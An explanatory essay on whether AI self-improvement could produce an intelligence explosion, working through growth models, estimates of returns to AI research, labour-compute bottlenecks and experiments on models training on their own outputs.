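If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite sum, capability has a limit however many generations there are. But if the times have a finite sum and the gains don't, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and capability passes every level by then.

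The two conditions are independent, so enormous gains can't make up for generation times that fall too slowly. Ord illustrates this with times that shrink as 1/n, which is slightly too slow, and as 1/n^1.01, which is just fast enough. With 1/n there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. With 1/n^1.01 there is a singularity even if the gains dwindle as 1/n, although the whole sequence would take about a century if the first generation took a year.

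### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, computing speed was doubling at regular intervals. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, argued that if AIs took over the work of making computers faster, and ran on those faster computers themselves, each doubling of speed would halve the time needed for the next.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
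| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 |

The intervals add up to four years, by which time the model has gone through infinitely many doublings.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed need not double with each generation for the total time to be finite. If the computers of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and the total stays under 3.3 years. If speed rises by a fixed increment, so that the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. The first hundred generations would take about 10 years and the first million about 29. The dividing line between a finite and an unlimited total is a speed that grows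 like n × log n × log log n and so on, which is only slightly faster than the fixed-increment case.

Solomonoff's model leaves out the rising research effort behind Moore's law, and a factory can't install new equipment quickly just because the engineers who designed it think quickly. Ord still finds the model instructive as a model of an explosion driven by efficiency.

How long each generation takes can greatly change how fast capability grows under the three models. Suppose a fixed-increment system starts at a capability of 100 and gains 10 points per generation, but each generation takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, capability exceeds every finite level within four years. A proportional system that gains 10 per cent per generation, with every generation taking two years, grows only exponentially and needs 49 generations, or 98 years, to reach 100 times its starting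 level.

Ord concludes that singular growth depends almost entirely on shortening the generations. This is mathematically correct, but it can make the size of the gains sound unimportant. In the example with halving times, the 31st generation would have to last less than a tenth of a second. By the end of it, fixed increments of 10 points would have raised capability from 100 to 410, while doubling every generation would have multiplied it by two billion. No laboratory will train a model in a tenth of a second, so the improvement function makes a huge difference over any realistic number of generations.

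### When generations can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvement loops, such as an agent's changes to its own harness, take seconds, but these affect only a small part of AI development. Better pretraining takes months. A replacement for the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. AI might shorten each of these times by a large factor and still reach some minimum.

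If gains are proportional and generation time has a floor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly today's speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth is again exponential but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

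Suppose each generation improves capability by 10 per cent and generation time falls from a year to a month. Annual growth rises from 10 per cent to 214 per cent and stays there until the ceiling begins to slow it. With fixed increments of 10 points, progress would rise from 10 points a year to 120 and stay at that rate. Both changes would be dramatic at first. Ord finds the proportional version quite plausible, but he assumes the constant percentage gain, and his theorem does not support it.

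Burtsev reaches a similar limit with a different model, in which a number R measures feedback and is above 1 when a small improvement leads to larger ones. More computing power and more researchers make improvements grow faster, but the growth rate can't exceed ln(R) divided by the time an improvement takes to reach a successor. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, a gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many chips the laboratory buys. To go faster, the laboratory has to shorten the delay or raise R.

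Progress could be very hard to manage even far below these limits. Ord notes that if AI made development ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, society would have to absorb a decade of progress each year.

### What local measurements can't settle

Measured rates of AI progress would climb year after year in both Ord's second phase and the early stages of a singularity. The two differ in whether generation time later reaches a floor or keeps shrinking, and a one-month floor would not show up in data from a period when generations still take six months.

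A longer record wouldn't remove the difficulty, because Ord's theorem concerns whether an infinite series has a finite sum, and any finite number of early terms is compatible with either answer. Ord would count an elasticity above 1 in the relation between capability and its rate of growth as limited evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below 1 as limited evidence against one.

He also suggests looking at how the elasticity has been changing and how much further generation times could fall. He thinks it may be good policy to require leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers. The laboratories could do this without agreeing on a capability scale, because generation times are measured in days.

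## How much research a more capable system adds

Whether one gain in AI leads to a larger one depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much extra research a better system can do. A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 contains both, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then, leaving out a constant,

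dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At 0.6, twice as many researchers make only 52 per cent more progress. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = R^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and research effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency divides its growth rate by 1.41. A laboratory that stopped hiring would keep improving its algorithms, but by a smaller percentage every year.

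To hold the percentage steady, the laboratory has to increase its effort. When A doubles, A^β rises by a factor of 2^β, so R must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to compensate. One doubling of efficiency therefore takes β/λ doublings of effort, and one doubling of effort yields λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the return to research:

r = λ/β

### When AI does the research

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, assuming that methods which make training cheaper also make the finished model cheaper to run. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, and we can put A in place of R:

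growth rate = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Doubling effort then more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles effort. If r is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, its percentage growth slows.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. With β at 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent more. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

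| Doublings of efficiency | Total time if r = 1.2 | Total time if r = 1 | Total time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| 20 | 5.6 years | 10 years | 31.9 years |

The accelerating case is less than a year ahead of the slowing one after five doublings, and 26 years ahead after 20. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.5 years, but that would require generation times to shrink towards zero.

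With a constant generation time, an r of 1 matches the proportional model if capability is measured by algorithmic efficiency. An r below 1 is often called a "fizzle", but it doesn't imply fixed increments. If λ is 0.6, an r of 0.8 makes efficiency grow roughly with the 6.7th power of time, and r has to fall to 0.375 before efficiency rises by the same amount each year. Below 0.375, the yearly gains shrink, but efficiency still grows without a ceiling.

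(Some papers use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt once AI supplies the research. That exponent also has its threshold at 1, but its values differ. It is 1.1 in the accelerating case above and 0.85 in the slowing one, where λ/β is 1.2 and 0.8.)

### Estimates of r

We don't have to wait for automated research to estimate r, because human researchers have already left a record. We can count how many times efficiency doubled while research effort doubled once. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made estimates of this kind for Epoch AI in 2024. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives Epoch's central figures:

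| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Image recognition, measured by training compute | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson think image recognition is the most relevant to advanced AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image recogniser to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. The 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either accelerate or slow down. Headcount is also only a rough measure of effort. If the average newcomer was less productive than existing researchers, effort grew more slowly than headcount and the true r is higher.

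r can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips that run AI, even though chips are the best-known case in Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude in their 2026 model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too. That would put β above zero, but r could still be above or below 1.

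Eth and Davidson adjust Epoch's figures upwards because measures of training efficiency leave out much of what software improvements do. Better fine-tuning and better scaffolding (a model's harness) might double r, and so might entirely new capabilities. They arrive at a range of about 1 to 4. But the historical gains all came while researchers' computing power was growing every year. If compute is held constant, they estimate that r is between 0.5 and 2, a range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.

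Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 more directly, using a measure of effort that includes compute for experiments as well as people. They take algorithmic efficiency for language models to be tripling each year, and research staff and experimental compute to be growing about threefold as well, so r is ln(3)/ln(3).

This figure depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency gains. One estimate, for pretraining at the largest scales, is 2.5-fold a year, which would make r about 0.8. Another, covering everything from pretraining to the final stages of training, is tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. The growth of effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency gains haven't sped up, r is lower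 than these estimates.

The record suggests that fully automated research on fixed hardware would produce roughly proportional growth in efficiency. We can't tell whether growth would be slightly faster or slower than that, and over 20 doublings the difference would be very large.

### A simulation with a distant limit

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the day AI can do all the work of AI research. In their scenario, 30 AI systems of equal ability replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The amount of compute stays constant. They define research effort as

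R = L^α × E^(1−α)

where L is labour and E is compute for experiments. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold. Because labour is now the only input that grows, the return to research becomes λα/β.

The simulation begins with a jump in speed. With λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.8. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't make researchers get in each other's way. Together, these changes multiply the pace by about 15. Five AI researchers in a survey thought the same scenario would speed up total AI progress by between 2 and 20 times. Davidson and Houlden sample the initial jump from a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

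After the jump, r determines whether progress speeds up further. They start from Epoch's figure for image recognition and adjust it in five steps:

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting improve as well | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
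| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgements with little data behind them, and together they raise r by a factor of nearly three and then lower it most of the way back. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That range puts 58 per cent of the draws above 1, so their estimate of a roughly 60 per cent chance of acceleration follows from the range they chose. A range of 0.3 to 2.7, which is equally wide on that scale, would have given 45 per cent.

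Davidson and Houlden also assume a limit to how good software can get. A person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ calculations. If the first AI that can automate research needs 10²⁸, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Human learning could itself be much more efficient, because the brain sees little data for its size, most of what a person who becomes an AI researcher learns in life has nothing to do with AI, and evolution had to build brains out of slow cells whose connections change only in response to nearby activity. They conclude that efficiency could rise by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before reaching the limit.

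This is the weakest part of the simulation, as they acknowledge. Even the 700-fold reduction in the compute needed to match GPT-2, which took seven years, is less than three factors of ten. The case for another 6 to 16 factors of ten rests on comparisons with the brain, and nobody understands the brain well enough to say how much better a learner could be.

With each doubling of software efficiency, r falls by the same amount, reaching zero at the limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after efficiency has risen about 70-fold. The feedback is weak even before that point, and the first doubling after automation shortens the next by only about 3 per cent. Most of the extra speed in the median case comes from the eightfold jump at the start.

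The simulation gives a 57 per cent chance that software alone will produce at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in a single year, and an 18 per cent chance of ten years of progress. Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. One problem is that weaker systems will probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrives, but the broad result holds in a version where AI takes over research gradually. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett are much more sceptical, and doubt that a software-driven explosion would improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten.

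This is a fixed-target model with a very distant target. Growth is faster than proportional for a while if r starts above 1, then slower, and finally stops at a level no builder can change. The disagreement with Erdil and Barnett is about how soon growth slows.

### The loop as it stands today

The simulation begins after full automation, but AI still does only part of the research. For today's loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two more elasticities. One is the percentage increase in research effort from a 1 per cent increase in AI capability. The other is the percentage increase in capability from a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency. The condition is:

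r × (effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when nobody hires more people or buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. The rule that r must exceed 1 is the special case in which AI does all the research and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds exactly 1 per cent to research effort.

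They use an r of 1. They estimate how much capability rises with efficiency from the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute would. A tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points on the index, so gaining one point requires about 15 per cent more efficiency.

The threshold follows from this. When r is 1, raising efficiency by another 15 per cent without losing speed takes 15 per cent more research effort. If the extra point of capability supplies that much effort, growth sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from one to the other made its research at least 15 per cent more productive. (Converting the index into other units would change both of the added elasticities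 but leave their product the same.)

To estimate how much each point raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff who answered a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.56, and the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

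As an average for the period, 9 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a fourfold gain in an engineer's tasks produces less than a fourfold gain in research, because research also takes compute. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The points and the survey answers are also for different models.

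But the average doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. Suppose research effort grew by half over the first 12 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last four. Each of those four points would have added about 28 per cent, far above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return to capability is probably rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

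The threshold itself depends on r. If r were 2.1, a point would need to add only about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. So if the tenfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress and the fourfold survey answer are both right, then by this calculation self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The result is currently below 1, but changing one disputed input can push it above 1, and I find that sensitivity more informative than the current result.

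Based on the published inputs, today's self-improvement loop would not sustain proportional growth in efficiency by itself. If staff and chips stopped increasing, each percentage gain would be smaller than the last, so the steady growth of recent years still depends on outside money and people.

### Naam's weaker loop

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, so his figure probably differs from their 1.8 because the inputs differ. If r is 1 and capability responds to efficiency as they assume, his range implies that each point on the index adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Over 16 points, research effort would have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, whereas the Anthropic survey suggests a factor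 of 4.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate this elasticity, which can give numbers as low as Naam's. They treat the AI workforce as the compute that runs it, multiplied by a quality factor that rises with capability. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running one for longer implies that one index point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. The effect on research as a whole is smaller, because AI workers are only one input. If a laboratory spends its budget efficiently, their importance can be estimated from the share of research spending that goes on running them.

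No laboratory publishes that share. If it were a tenth, a point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger, as Naam says. The survey method measures how much faster engineers say they work, while the spending method measures how much of the research budget AI workers account for, and the two currently give very different results.

The spending method avoids flattering self-reports, but it can go out of date quickly. If the share of research compute going to coding agents can grow 100-fold in six months, a figure from the start of the year is a poor guide to the end of it. The method also shows how much the loop could strengthen. If AI workers accounted for half of research spending, a point would add 7.5 to 15 per cent, which reaches the threshold only at the top of the range. If they accounted for all of it, a point would add 15 to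 30 per cent.

Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, he also argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that experiments show running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether.

If that holds for AI research, λ is lower for copies of a model than it was for people, and r is lower too. With β at 0.5, cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.6. But a research field contains many problems, and a laboratory can give different agents different ones. The experiments are good evidence about putting a thousand agents on one hard question, but weaker evidence about spreading them across a thousand questions, which is closer to what λ measures.

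### Can labour replace computing power?

OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If experiments are the limit on progress, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses σ per cent more compute per worker. A standard formula for research effort, with equal weight on labour L and experimental compute E, is

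R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of L × E, which is Davidson and Houlden's assumption with α at 0.5. With compute fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 2.0 times |

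If σ is 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double research effort, however many are added. The Jones model then behaves as it does with a fixed staff, and each percentage gain in efficiency is smaller than the last. If σ is 2, limited compute barely slows the loop.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025, using changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. If labour and compute replace each other easily, laboratories should shift their spending towards whichever gets cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether researchers need larger experiments as their models get larger. If a laboratory buys far more compute per researcher after compute prices fall, it might be replacing people with chips, which would suggest a high σ, or it might just need bigger experiments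 to learn anything useful about bigger models.

The most direct reply to the bottleneck argument, from Eth and Davidson, is that better algorithms let experiments run on less compute. If each experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of AI researchers. In the formula above, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, and laboratories use their efficiency gains to train more powerful models on the same chips, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

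Some evidence suggests that small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to waste less compute by catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it once the result is clear. The AI researchers could also concentrate on fine-tuning or scaffolding, where experiments need little compute.

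The best evidence on the other side is that algorithms have improved at different rates at different scales. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pretraining efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Some of the most valuable improvements may therefore help only at scales that earlier researchers couldn't reach, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run out of such improvements to find.

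Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which M is training compute and capability is

C = min(A, M) × M

With M at 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them from 100 to 200 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. The number of chips determines this fixed target, so only more chips can raise it. The real relationship is surely less abrupt, but the closer it is to this one, the less a brilliant AI researcher can achieve on existing hardware.

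In practice, compute won't stay fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They expect it to be slower than the software loop, since it depends on investors, power supplies and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

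Growing compute also makes the software loop harder to observe. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and some critics replied that the company's spending on compute had been growing even faster.

An experiment could separate the effects of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, the case for a software-driven explosion would be much stronger.

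## What happens when models train on their own outputs

A model can help train a slightly better version of itself. It answers each question in a set many times, rates its own answers and trains on the ones it rated highest. The new version then does the same. This loop covers much less than a laboratory's, because people choose the questions, the training method and the network design in advance. But it needs little enough compute that researchers can run several rounds and see how the gains change.

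Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right, and when it checks them it accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57 per cent of its new training data is right. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, that figure would stay at 40 per cent. The gain therefore depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, even when it can't reliably produce the right ones.

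The errors that remain after the first round are the ones the judge has already accepted. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it accepts everything in the second round, and accuracy stays at 57 per cent. If it were as good at catching the remaining errors as it was in the first round, accuracy would rise to 73 per cent in the second round and 84 in the third. The odds of a right answer would double each time, so growth would be proportional when measured in odds.

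If nothing checks the outputs that models train on, each successor can be worse than the last. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the evidence on model collapse, in which each generation trains on more of its predecessors' output and loses some of the variety in the original data. Suppose an unusual but correct method appears in one answer in a thousand, and the successor trains on a thousand answers. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the method, and if the successor never learns it, later models can't recover it from the successor's answers. The usual remedies are to keep the original data in the training set, so that the method can return, and to use a reliable verifier to remove bad answers.

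### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model can gain from its own judgement. Its measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers the model selects minus the accuracy of all the model's answers. In the example above, the gap is 17 percentage points. If training reproduces the selected answers faithfully, the gap is also the gain from one round of training.

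Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. Going from 40 to 57 per cent covers 17 of the 60 missing points, a relative gap of 28 per cent. They calculate this for each question and average the results. The relative gap is essentially the share s in the fixed-target model, with the target T at a perfect score.

The experiments sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. When the models reasoned about each answer before scoring it, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one set of results for Qwen-2 models, the absolute gap was 0.6 points with 0.5 billion weights, 2.8 with 1.5 billion, 2.0 with 7 billion and 2.1 with 72 billion.

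A much larger builder therefore improves its successor by about as many percentage points as a small one does, which is closest to the fixed-increment model, although it removes a larger share of the errors. These results cover only a single round.

Song and colleagues also had some models judge other models' answers. A stronger judge produced a larger gap when the generator stayed the same, while a stronger generator produced a smaller gap when the judge stayed the same, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. When one model plays both roles, these effects work in opposite directions, which may be why the absolute gap doesn't grow with model size.

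How much a model gains by selecting among its own answers also depends on the task. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model got 41 per cent right, but selection added less than a third of a percentage point, because recognising the right answer requires knowing the same fact as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing from selection, while the largest solved under 9 per cent of the puzzles but gained 17 percentage points. Checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one, but the smaller models couldn't reliably do even that. Greater ability can therefore make a new kind of self-improvement possible, which a smooth curve fitted to the smaller models wouldn't have predicted.

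Song and colleagues then ran the loop repeatedly on GSM8K, with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. This is the fixed-target pattern, and the limit seems to come mainly from the verifier. Combining three methods of judging gave the largest Qwen-2 model a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each method alone.

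Some of the early gain came from formatting rather than better reasoning. In the first round, the two smallest models improved by more than their gaps predicted, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format. All the models are also far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The experiment is still valuable because it varies both the number of rounds and the size of the model. Repeating it with recent models would show whether stronger judges allow improvement to continue for more rounds.

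### A curve for the whole loop

A 2025 model of self-improvement predicts the whole curve from the same gap. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, treat one model as both a solver and a verifier. The solver's uncertainty, S, is high when the model assigns a low probability to its own typical answers. The verifier's uncertainty, V, is the same measure for the best answer the model can pick from several. Lower values are better, and the gap S − V drives the improvement of both:

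dS/dt = −αE

dV/dt = −βE

Here t counts passes through the training loop, and E increases linearly with the gap. α and β are the rates at which the solver and the verifier improve. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger, so the solver catches up with the verifier and improvement slows toward zero. Both uncertainties then approach their limits exponentially, as in the fixed-target rule. At the rate fitted for one model with a billion weights, each pass closes about 22 per cent of the remaining distance.

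In the experiments, self-improvement raised the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 30 to 45 per cent on MATH and from 73 to 89 per cent on GSM8K. Exponential curves fitted its uncertainty over ten passes with an R² above 0.9, but many curves that flatten out would fit ten points about as well. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a model can be confident and wrong. None of the models had more than 8 billion weights, so the results add little to what Song and colleagues found about size.

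The equations are most useful for showing what would have to change for the loop to continue. If the improvement runs until the gap closes completely, the solver's total gain is the starting gap multiplied by α/(α − β):

| Speed of the verifier's improvement compared with the solver's | Total gain for the solver |
|---|---|
| Verifier doesn't improve | 1 × the starting gap |
| Half as fast | 2 × the starting gap |
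| Nine tenths as fast | 10 × the starting gap |
| Equally fast | No limit, with the same gain on each pass |
| Faster | No limit, with gains that grow by a fixed percentage |

The last two rows go beyond the cases that Sun and colleagues consider, and they would need another measure of ability because uncertainty can't fall below zero. But they show that the same loop can produce shrinking, constant or growing gains, depending on whether the model's judgement improves as fast as its answers, which it didn't in the experiments.

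Outside answers raised the limit only when they were more accurate than the ones the model could pick out for itself. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. On MATH, this raised Phi-4-mini's final score by 1.2 points and a small Llama model's by 3.4 points. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek's answers were less accurate than the Llama model's own selections, the Llama model finished 0.8 points lower.

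### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning often replaces the model's judgement with an exact test, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of checks on a program. Such a test misses few errors, but the model can learn only from the correct answers it produces.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They compared trained models with their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) and gave both many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

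pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each one on a single attempt. After training, the model has a 90 per cent chance on the first problem and no chance on the second. Its pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26 to 43 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

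The base models might have succeeded through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models could solve. A base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such questions it answered. They conclude that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. If so, the target is the range of problems the base model can already solve. The trained models were still far from that target, with pass@1 scores more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

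A model that solves a problem at the first attempt is far more useful than one that needs 256, especially when no test can pick out the correct attempt. Sunehag uses "grasp" to mean the performance a system can reach across different budgets of work. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system performs at least as well on every budget. The trained models in Yue and colleagues' study do better than their base models on small budgets but don't dominate them. Losing rare correct answers matters in a self-improvement loop, because an answer that disappears in one round can't be a training example in the next.

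### Evidence that training can extend a model's range

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model can solve new problems by getting better at skills it already has. Longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes a hundred-step problem about once in 38,000 attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned a new kind of step.

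A model can also gain abilities while its overall score falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training against an exact test. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so total pass@256 fell. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

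Studies of what changes inside the models have found evidence both that training forms new patterns and that it amplifies existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and became significant by the end. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the weights change in nearly straight lines, and takes this as evidence that training mostly amplifies patterns that were dominant from the start. Both findings could hold, since training could mostly amplify old patterns while forming a few new ones.

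In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training usually raised the share of mathematics problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 4 to 10 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent.

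Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the Qwen model used before and after training, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Yet 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, all of the base model's answers compared every pair of matches, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

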